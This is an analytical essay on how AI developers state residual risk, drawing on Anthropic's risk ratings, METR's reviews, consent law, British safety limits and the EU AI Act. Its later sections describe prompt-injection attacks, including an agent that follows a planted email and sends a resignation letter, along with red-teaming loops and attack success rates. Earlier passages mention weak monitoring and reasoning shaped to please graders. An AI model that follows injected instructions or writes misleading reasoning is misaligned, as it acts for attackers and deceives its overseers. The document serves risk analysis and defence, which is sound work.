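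In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for sabotage, which it now called "misalignment in high-stakes settings", from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company had not yet reviewed the transcripts from one incident, which involved its model Mythos 5. It also said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

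This last remark makes the change hard to interpret. Anthropic may have come to think that a catastrophe was more probable (a change in direct uncertainty), or it may have kept roughly the same estimate but trusted it less (a change in indirect uncertainty). A single word covers both. Readers also can't tell how large the change was, because there is no published boundary between "very low" and "low".

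The argument behind the new rating is more detailed than the rating, but it has the same problem. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe misalignment that is unknown to the company and present across most situations, and that if they did, somebody would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Suppose that "somewhat likely" means 60% and that such a model would always cause a catastrophe unless somebody stopped it. If "very unlikely" means 10%, as it can for the IPCC, the chance of catastrophe is 10% × 40% = 4%. If it means 0.1%, the chance is 1 in 2,500. These numbers are illustrative and the second assumption is very pessimistic, but the same words allow answers that differ by a factor of 100.

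Anthropic was also less sure about automated research than before. Axios quotes it as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When a model passes nearly every task in a test, a better model can't score much higher, so the test no longer shows how fast models are improving. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating for this risk stayed at "low", but the February table had "very low". Either rating could be read as February's, because Anthropic's summary also called the risks "low" for all four threats.

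The same commentary reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and retroactively changed its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. A risk estimate that assumes a safeguard is working will be too low while the safeguard is failing. Anthropic also disclosed weaknesses in its evidence. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, discusses one case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored, and others in which training had put grading pressure on models' written reasoning. If a model learns to write reasoning that graders like, the reasoning becomes less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. These disclosures make the report look worse, but readers can learn much more from them than from the ratings.

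### METR's reviews

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's ratings while criticising the case for them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February section on automated research and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

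Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to its coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it, which Anthropic's argument had overlooked. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if Anthropic's evidence had been all it had. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

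The most important review, from October, concerned the new rating of "low" for misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the rating was right. However, they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

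These judgements are consistent. Someone can think a house is unlikely to burn down because it contains little that burns, and still have no faith in its smoke alarm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. This affects how long the rating will last, because capabilities are what developers are working hardest to increase. Writing "low, because the models are not yet capable enough" instead of just "low" would warn readers that the next model needs a new estimate.

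The review was fairly lightweight. Its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it did neither. Examples left out of the public version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even careful readers of the public version could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

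METR had much more access when it looked at automated research again in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) supports Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A low risk rating doesn't rule that out, so a reader who saw only the rating would not learn that the threshold might have been crossed.

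Readers can't check much of the evidence for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information would have that effect, publishing it could increase risk. METR was free to share its main conclusions and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

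### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have based their public statements more on capabilities than on overall ratings of risk. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI commits to releasing a model that reaches "High" only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition of harm is more exact than "catastrophic", but "sufficiently minimise" is no more precise about probability than "low".

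OpenAI also makes more cautious statements. When it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met that threshold. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Saying that a capability cannot be ruled out doesn't tell the public how likely it is, but it explains the precautions without claiming to know more than the evidence shows.

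The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. The company also sets earlier alert thresholds for its tests, so that it has time to prepare. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case meant to show that the risk has fallen to a manageable level.

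An outside tester can challenge a claim about a capability more easily than a rating of overall risk, because the tester can check whether the model does a specific thing. The remaining risk also depends on how many people would misuse the capability and how often the safeguards would stop them. Two models at the same capability level could pose very different risks, for example if one company screens its users and the other publishes the model's weights. Anthropic tries to account for all of this in its ratings because overall risk matters more than capability alone, but this makes the ratings harder to check.

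Outsiders can make the companies easier to compare by asking them all the same question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running outside their developers' control. It covers February 16 to March 16, so a reader in December can see that it does not assess the models in use by then.

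### Unreasonable confidence and false precision

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, criticises company frameworks for implying an unreasonable degree of confidence. A company that sorts models into levels and matches each level to a set of safeguards appears to know how dangerous its models are and how well the safeguards work. *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, a MIRI paper (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), gives a reason to doubt this. A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with better instructions or tools. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for a model's capabilities, but not the maximum needed to justify a rating of "low".

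METR's May review suggests that if millions of people use a model and nobody reports that it has automated a field of research, the model probably can't do so, whatever the tests missed. No single team of testers can produce this kind of evidence. However, it arrives only after release, and it doesn't help with models that a company keeps for its own use, such as the "Model 2" in Anthropic's August report.

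Requiring a company to put a number on the remaining risk is one way to make its confidence visible. The main objection is that a figure such as "0.3 percent" would look like a measurement but be a guess, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies define how much risk is too much, but base their decisions mainly on capabilities for now, because risk estimates are not reliable enough.

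Vague words also lose information that forecasters have. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts about world politics. Rounding the probabilities into a few broad bands, like those that words such as "likely" stand for, made the forecasts less accurate. So the precision of at least some judgement-based probabilities is informative. But these forecasters answered questions that were later clearly resolved, which let them learn from their mistakes. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe get almost no such feedback.

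The objection is strong against a single figure with a decimal point, but much weaker against a wide range that the company labels as a judgement. For example, a developer could write (the numbers here are illustrative): "Eight of our staff estimated the chance that our models cause a catastrophe in the next six months. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200. We have no record of such events to check them against, and most of the eight would raise their estimates if our next model could work unsupervised for a month." Readers are unlikely to mistake this for a measurement. It also shows that one person at the company thinks the risk is 500 times what another does, which the word "low" would hide.

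Outsiders still cannot judge from numbers whether a company is right. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks the greatest need is for companies and outside investigators to publish much more concrete evidence, so that other scientists can form their own views. On this account, eight people's guesses would be much less useful than the test results and incident records they had looked at.

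A developer that considers even a wide range of probabilities too precise could still publish limits on the words it uses to describe risk. For instance, it might state that it will never call a risk "low" if it thinks the chance of catastrophe within a year is above 1 in 1,000. Readers would then know the highest chance it could mean by "low", and it would not have to estimate the risk more exactly than it does now.

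## Who may accept the remaining risk

A company can state the remaining risk precisely without settling whether anyone should have to live with it. A surgeon faces the same question. She cannot promise a cure, but she can promise to take care, and she can tell the patient what might go wrong and let him decide. If he agrees and the operation fails despite her care, he has little to complain about. An AI developer that publishes its model's risks and then releases the model might hope the public will see its position the same way.

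### What doctors have to disclose

In 1959, Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had an operation on his spine. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1 percent of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. Within hours he could not move his legs, and he still needed crutches nine years later.

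Spence testified that 1 percent was "a very slight possibility" and that mentioning it might put patients off surgery they needed. At the time, most American courts would have asked whether doctors in the area customarily disclosed the risk. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that test because it would let doctors decide how much patients get to know. The court also declined to require "full" disclosure, since no doctor can discuss every remote risk. It held that doctors must disclose *material* risks, those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely find significant when deciding about the treatment. Even a very small chance of death or serious disability can be material. Doctors do not have to mention dangers that most people know about, such as infection.

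Under this rule, a doctor who hides a material risk owes damages only if the harm occurs and a prudent person who knew of the risk would have refused the treatment. The court ordered a new trial, which Canterbury lost. The jury thought he had undermined his case by agreeing to a second operation after the first had left him partly paralysed, according to *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78*, an obituary from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses.

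The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test much later, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk because she thought the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small. The risk of nerve damage in the arm was about 0.2 percent in such cases, and the risk of a blocked umbilical cord, which can cause brain damage or death, was under 0.1 percent. McLellan also testified that most women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean section, which she did not think was in their interest. During the birth, the baby's shoulders got stuck. He was short of oxygen for 12 minutes and has cerebral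 palsy.

The lower courts had focused on the small risk of grave injury and found that McLellan had no duty to mention it. The Supreme Court focused on the 9 to 10 percent risk of the emergency itself, which is also dangerous and traumatic for the mother. It ruled that she should have disclosed this risk and discussed a caesarean. McLellan's own evidence that most women would have changed their minds helped show that the risk was material.

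Frontier developers also choose which event to report. A company could truthfully write that a catastrophe is very unlikely and leave out how often attackers get past its safeguards. If many customers would act differently once they knew that rate, the Supreme Court's reasoning suggests the company should publish it.

The British test goes further than the American one, because a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would care about it. The UK Supreme Court added that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the benefits matter to her, and what the alternatives are. A pianist and a lawyer could reasonably make different decisions about the same 1 percent risk to a hand. Doctors must also make themselves understood, and "bombarding" a patient with technical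 information or routinely asking for a signature does not fulfil this duty.

### The promise of a perfect hand

A doctor who discloses risks can still promise too much. In *Hawkins v. McGee* (1929), the New Hampshire Supreme Court considered two statements by a surgeon who wanted to replace scar tissue on a boy's burned palm with skin from the boy's chest. The surgeon told the boy's father that his son would be in hospital for "three or four days, not over four". According to testimony, he also said, "I will guarantee to make the hand a hundred percent perfect hand". The hand did not turn out well, and the boy sued.

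The court held that the first statement was only an opinion or prediction, so the surgeon owed nothing when the recovery took longer. The second could be a binding guarantee if the jury found he had meant it to be taken at face value. The surgeon argued that nobody would take it that way, since everyone knows surgery is uncertain. But there was evidence that he had repeatedly asked the father to let him operate, and the boy's lawyer suggested that he wanted to experiment with skin grafting, in which he had little experience. The jury could therefore conclude that he gave the guarantee to get the father and son to consent.

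The boy's case rested on the surgeon's promise alone, so he did not have to prove carelessness. The trial court had already dismissed a separate negligence claim, according to the published report of *Hawkins v. McGee*. The New Hampshire Supreme Court set the damages at the difference in value between the hand he was promised and the hand he had. He could not claim separately for the pain of the operation, because he would have suffered it even if the operation had succeeded. In Searle and Vanderveken's terms, the surgeon had asserted P without mentioning any compensation Q, so the court decided what Q should be.

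A salesman who tells a hesitant customer "I guarantee that our agent will never delete your files" is in a similar position to the surgeon. He would be much safer giving a forecast such as "we expect about 12 of our 200,000 customers to lose data", although contracts and consumer law also affect what he would owe.

### Side effects that are "common" or "rare"

Patients who are told about a risk can still misjudge its size. In 1998, the European Commission recommended that leaflets in medicine packages use standard words for how often side effects occur. "Common" means that a side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 people, and "rare" means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Berry, Knapp and Raynor (2002), in *Provision of information about drug side-effects to patients*, asked more than 750 people in four studies to estimate the chance of a side effect from words or numbers. The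 words led to "gross overestimation", and Berry and colleagues advised against using them in leaflets until researchers knew more about how patients interpret them.

The same three researchers, Knapp, Raynor and Berry, then tested people who were taking the medicine themselves. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients* (2004), they gave 120 patients on statins, which lower cholesterol, a statement about the risk of one side effect. The statement expressed the risk as a word for half the patients and as a number for the other half.

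| Side effect | Rate | Label | Average estimate from the label | Average estimate from the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | 2.5% | "common" | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | 0.04% | "rare" | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read the word "rare" overestimated the risk by a factor of 450 on average. Those who saw the number still overestimated it by a factor of about 50, though a few very high answers can raise an average a lot.

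Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, combined the results of ten trials that compared words with numbers for describing the risk of side effects. People who saw words gave higher estimates of the risk than people who saw numbers, by about 35 percentage points for "common" side effects and 10 points for "rare" ones. People who saw numbers were also more willing to take the medicine. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, and in nine of them participants only imagined being patients, so the effect on real decisions is less certain.

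Two studies together suggest that a number helps most when it is given without the word. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, describe a trial with 339 people in which a word and a numerical range together produced higher estimates than the range alone for every side effect. In the climate experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por, adding numbers to words improved understanding compared with words alone.

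Ratings such as Anthropic's have the further problem that "low" has no official definition, and people misread even "rare", which has one. Patients who overestimate a risk may refuse a medicine that would help them. Even good disclosure may not prevent many injuries. Yang and colleagues found that numbers and clearer leaflets generally helped people understand the information, but none of the 27 studies they reviewed directly showed a reduction in medication errors or harm from medicines.

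### Testing the comparison with medical consent

The argument for treating AI disclosure like medical consent has four premises:

1. The developer has told the person about the material risks.
2. The person understands them.
3. The person can refuse.
4. The person bears the risk, and nobody else does.

If all four are true, the person may accept the risk, and a developer that has taken reasonable care does not wrong them if the harm occurs. This argument works well for some of the people AI affects and fails completely for others.

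A woman who uses a chatbot for her tax return probably knows that chatbots make mistakes, much as patients know about infections. She is less likely to know that a web page the chatbot reads could contain an attacker's hidden instructions, so the company should tell her. If it does this on page 30 of its terms of service, her click on "I agree" is about as weak a form of consent as a routine signature on a hospital form. The chatbot could explain the risk and, unlike a leaflet, answer her questions, but the company's product would then be describing its own dangers.

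A user who does her taxes with a chatbot can consent to the remaining risk even though the developer does not know all the risks. Patients in early drug trials also accept unknown risks, provided that the doctors tell them that the risks are unknown. The user can do her taxes without the chatbot, and she pays the fine if it invents a deduction, so her consent covers this use fairly well. It would not cover asking for the right dose of a medicine for her neighbour's child, because the child would bear the risk.

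An employee whose firm adopts an AI agent is in a weaker position. The vendor describes the risks to the firm's managers, who may not tell him about them before they connect the agent to his email. He might lose his job if he refuses to use it. A patient who will die without surgery can still validly consent to it, but the surgeon did not cause the illness, whereas an employer who tells staff to use the agent or leave has created the bad alternative. The risk also falls on other people, whose secrets are in the employee's inbox. Workplace safety law deals with such unequal relationships mainly by placing duties on employers that apply even when a worker has agreed to the danger.

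The argument fails for a bystander who has never used AI and could die in an epidemic that an attacker started with a model's help. He may have read and understood every Risk Report, but he has no way to refuse the risk. Even if he were willing to accept it, he could not accept it for his neighbours. Disclosure can help him decide how to vote or what to campaign for, but it does not make him responsible for the outcome.

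Medicine does not always meet the fourth premise either. Montgomery's son suffered the worst injury in her case, and he could not consent. The law left the decision to his mother, who shared some of the risk and could be expected to care about his welfare.

### Deciding for people who cannot refuse

A defender of releasing frontier models can reply that no society asks every bystander for permission before allowing a risky activity. Not every pedestrian has agreed to let other people drive, and if each of them had a veto, there would be no cars. Governments accept such risks on everyone's behalf. They weigh the benefits, set speed limits and require insurance, and voters can replace them if they manage the risks badly.

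This reply shows that individual consent is too much to demand. But it lets a public authority accept the risk, not the company that profits from the release. A developer cannot use the reply to justify accepting the residual risk on its own unless an authority has at least left that decision to it.

The authority must also meet some of the conditions that made Montgomery's mother–child case acceptable. It has to know the facts, which may include evidence that a company withholds from the public, such as the material that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. It needs the power to block a release. It should also answer to the people at risk, which is harder to arrange for AI than for road traffic. A government answers to its own voters, but an epidemic can spread to countries that have no frontier developer and no say in what developers elsewhere do. International agreements could give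 those countries some influence, though negotiating them takes time.

Even an authority that answers to everyone could treat a minority unfairly, for example by putting all the dangerous factories next to one town. This is one reason safety regulators cap the risk to each individual as well as comparing total costs and benefits.

### Britain's limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, has published numerical limits of this kind. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions. HSE normally rules out "unacceptable" risks whatever their benefits, and regards "broadly acceptable" ones as insignificant. People put up with the "tolerable" risks in between for their benefits, on the understanding that these risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically.

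| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Risk of death for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Anyone's risk of death | Broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

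The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. HSE describes the public limit as applying to people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". The framework therefore seems to give consent some weight, while still protecting workers from risks they might agree to run.

HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than the limits require. In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. The regulator also acts on risks well below its limits. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year, but HSE still took firm action where landlords had skipped simple safety checks to save money.

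These limits would not work for AI catastrophes without major changes. HSE would call a 1 in 1 million risk of death per year broadly acceptable for an individual. If AI posed that risk to each of the world's 8 billion people this year, 8,000 would die on average. A 1 in 1 million chance that everyone dies could also produce the same individual risk. HSE recognises that a low average risk can add up to an unacceptable total, and it uses the 50-death limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It based that limit on the risk from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged just tolerable. But HSE warns that the limit may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam, and an epidemic differs even more from an accident at a chemical plant.

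In practice, how much risk may remain depends mostly on the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling. An employer has to compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

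An employer may therefore have to pay for a safety measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no formula for how much more, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb. They expect employers to spend up to three times the benefit to protect workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. The rule comes from a 1949 ruling. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a trade magazine article, points out that the ruling concerned a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act on which British safety regulation now rests. In June 2025, however, HSE wrote that it was moving its wider framework to new webpages and had no intention of changing the principles.

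Suppose HSE applied ALARP to a frontier developer, and a new safeguard would halve the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 10,000 people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. That would save five lives a year on average. If the regulator values each life at £2 million, the benefit is £10 million a year. If the developer must spend up to ten times the benefit, it would have to add the safeguard unless it cost more than about £100 million a year. But if both probabilities were 100 times smaller, the threshold would be only £1 million a year. Estimates of AI risk can easily differ that much, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the law requires a safeguard that costs £20 million a year.

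HSE usually avoids such calculations by asking whether an employer follows established good practice. A new technology may have no established practice, in which case the employer has to compare the risk with the sacrifice. One company's strict standard doesn't automatically become the rule for its competitors, because HSE first has to evaluate it and recognise it as good practice. An AI developer could use this to resist copying a rival's expensive safeguards.

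HSE also tells its inspectors that ALARP does not mean zero risk. They should expect some accidents even where an employer has done everything the law requires, because only stopping an activity removes its risk entirely.

### The European Union's rules

A safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe", as Feakins and colleagues put it, so somebody must first decide what is acceptable. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires a decision like this for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider has to reduce risks until the residual risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the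 system. ISO/IEC's guide ranks safety measures in the same order.

The Act contains no numerical limit like HSE's, and Article 9 does not say who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice it is usually the provider, because the Act lets providers of most kinds of high-risk system check their own compliance, though authorities can challenge them later. The Act originally applied Article 9 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on Article 9 will need to check which date applies to their system.

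General-purpose models such as Claude come under other articles of the Act, which require the providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code and Meta refused, but companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties.

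A company that signs the Code has to set criteria for acceptable risk and go ahead only if its model meets them. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how this could work. It is a template based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. The developer sorts models into tiers by capability and lists the safeguards that each tier requires. One tier, for example, covers models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The developer then judges whether each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again.

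METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers can choose others. It also says it does not believe its own example reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could follow a procedure much like the template's and still accept more risk than METR thinks it should.

Under the Code, the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and is the first to apply them. This resembles the medical custom that the D.C. Circuit rejected in 1972, when the judges wanted the law to set the standard for doctors, "rather than one which physicians may or may not impose upon themselves". The Code's approach is defensible for now, because developers know their models best and nobody has a well-tested limit to replace theirs. The developer also has to justify its decision to the EU's AI Office, which can object. But the people exposed to the risk have little influence on where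 the developer sets the limit.

### Supervision that loosens in stages

A regulator can also begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence comes in. Suppose that a state let an AI system write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, and that the physicians' role shrank in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
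- From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The state would have no guarantee that the AI would prescribe correctly. But it could limit the harm from mistakes by letting the system choose only from a short list of topical treatments. That would rule out isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. Patients could also refuse and see a doctor instead, so the scheme would meet the conditions for consent much better than most uses of AI.

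By the rule of three, if the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 percent. If they still find none after 500, it falls to 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, as long as later patients resemble the earlier ones and the physicians notice the errors. Checking 500 prescriptions would not reveal a dangerous reaction that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

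A regulator can reasonably learn from mistakes during a staged release when one bad prescription harms one patient and a doctor can usually correct it. A frontier developer can learn about everyday failures this way too. But if one conversation in a billion helps someone start an epidemic, a developer who reviewed the first 500 conversations would almost certainly miss it, and would probably miss it in a weekly sample too.

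## What computer security says about imperfect protection

Safes are rated by how long they resist a break-in, and their makers do not promise that nobody can open them. UL, an American company that tests products, rates a safe TL-15 if its door withstands skilled testers with power tools for 15 minutes, and TL-30 if it withstands them for 30. A jeweller who buys a TL-30 safe also needs an alarm that brings the police within half an hour, and insurance in case they come late. If the salesman had called the safe unbreakable, the jeweller might have bought neither.

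Computer security specialists avoid claims of perfect protection for similar reasons. They ask how much an attack would cost the attacker, how soon the defender would notice it, and how well the defender could recover. Cost matters because a thief will usually stop when attempts cost more than they bring in. If a successful attack earns $1,000 and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, an attempt is profitable on average if it costs less than $10. A defence that cuts the success rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers that limit to $1.

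This helps less against automated attacks, which may cost a fraction of a cent per attempt, and it may not deter attackers who want something other than money. Recovery has limits too, since nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. It is most dangerous with agents, which can send emails or spend money. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode that clicks and types on the user's behalf. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent instead followed the instructions in a planted email and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive.

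The demonstration appears in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025). OpenAI wrote there that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes firm security guarantees difficult.

OpenAI instead offered a "rapid response loop". It trained a language model to attack the agent, using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. The attacking model can test attacks on a simulation of the agent and has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. When it finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and looks for ways to improve the safeguards around the agent. OpenAI can also imitate attacks that it sees outsiders use and put them through the same process. The attacking model had already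 found strategies that appeared in neither OpenAI's human testing nor outside reports, and OpenAI had just updated Atlas in response to a new class of attack.

OpenAI was honest about the likely outcome and described real work, but it made few commitments that customers could hold it to. It didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the update, or set a deadline for fixing new attacks. Its stated goal is that users can trust the agent "the way you'd trust a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", but there is no obvious way to tell if it has missed this goal. Anthropic's goal for finding jailbreaks at least included a comparison and a date. OpenAI could have promised, for example, to train the agent against every new class of attack within 30 days and to publish how often it did so.

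OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, give it narrow instructions, and check what it asks them to confirm. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* acknowledges that this advice may not prevent every attack. Advice to users comes last in ISO/IEC's ranking of safety measures. A user who has to supervise every step also benefits less from having an agent.

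Two weeks before OpenAI's statement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a similar warning with a fuller explanation. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by NCSC technical director David C, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem in which visitors to a website could slip commands into its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database treat whatever a visitor types purely as data. Language models have no boundary between instructions and data, because they process both as one sequence of tokens and predict what comes next. David C therefore thought it "very possible" that developers would never fully fix prompt injection.

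David C advised developers to assume that an attacker can confuse the model, and to limit what the model can do. An agent that reads emails from strangers should be allowed to do no more than those strangers would be. He also advised keeping detailed logs, since attackers usually need several tries and failed attempts can reveal an attack. He told customers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and added that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI did not raise that possibility in its statement about Atlas.

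His explanation supports an objection to OpenAI's comparison with scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses that nobody designed, whereas developers chose to build agents on models that cannot reliably tell a user's orders from a stranger's text, and then connected those agents to people's inboxes. Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses, unlike human victims, who differ from one another, so an attack that fools one copy may fool a million.

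A defender of the comparison can reply that the remedies are much the same. Banks cap what a clerk can transfer and ask for a second signature so that they do not rely on every clerk to recognise every fraud, much as David C would cap what an agent can do. This is a good reply about how to reduce the damage, but it does not answer the objection about responsibility. A company that calls prompt injection a design flaw has to explain why it is selling a product with that flaw, while a company that calls it a kind of scam can more easily ask users to be careful.

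Some designs allow firm promises about particular actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes FIDES, a Microsoft approach that controls how information flows through an agent system and aims to block hidden instructions every time instead of most of the time. The simplest version is to remove abilities, such as network access, but an agent that cannot send anything also cannot answer the user's email.

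### Attack success rates and their conditions

Developers can give customers more information than "not solved" by publishing attack success rates. In some of the newest results, attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never succeeded across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent against the earlier Opus 4.8.

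Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a very good result. But the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 2.3 percent on the success rate, and real attackers may be better than the one in the test.

The number of attempts matters at least as much as the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n:

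| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 92% |

Halving the success rate of each attempt roughly halves the attacker's chance of succeeding over 10 attempts, but makes little difference over 500. A developer that detects and bans an attacker after 10 attempts therefore gains far more than one that halves the success rate and lets the attacker continue. An attacker can also reach many victims at once. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious page, an attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time compromises about 1,000 of them.

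Real attempts are not independent, however. In Gray Swan's test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. At least one attempt succeeded in 33.6 percent of cases after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38 and 99 percent.

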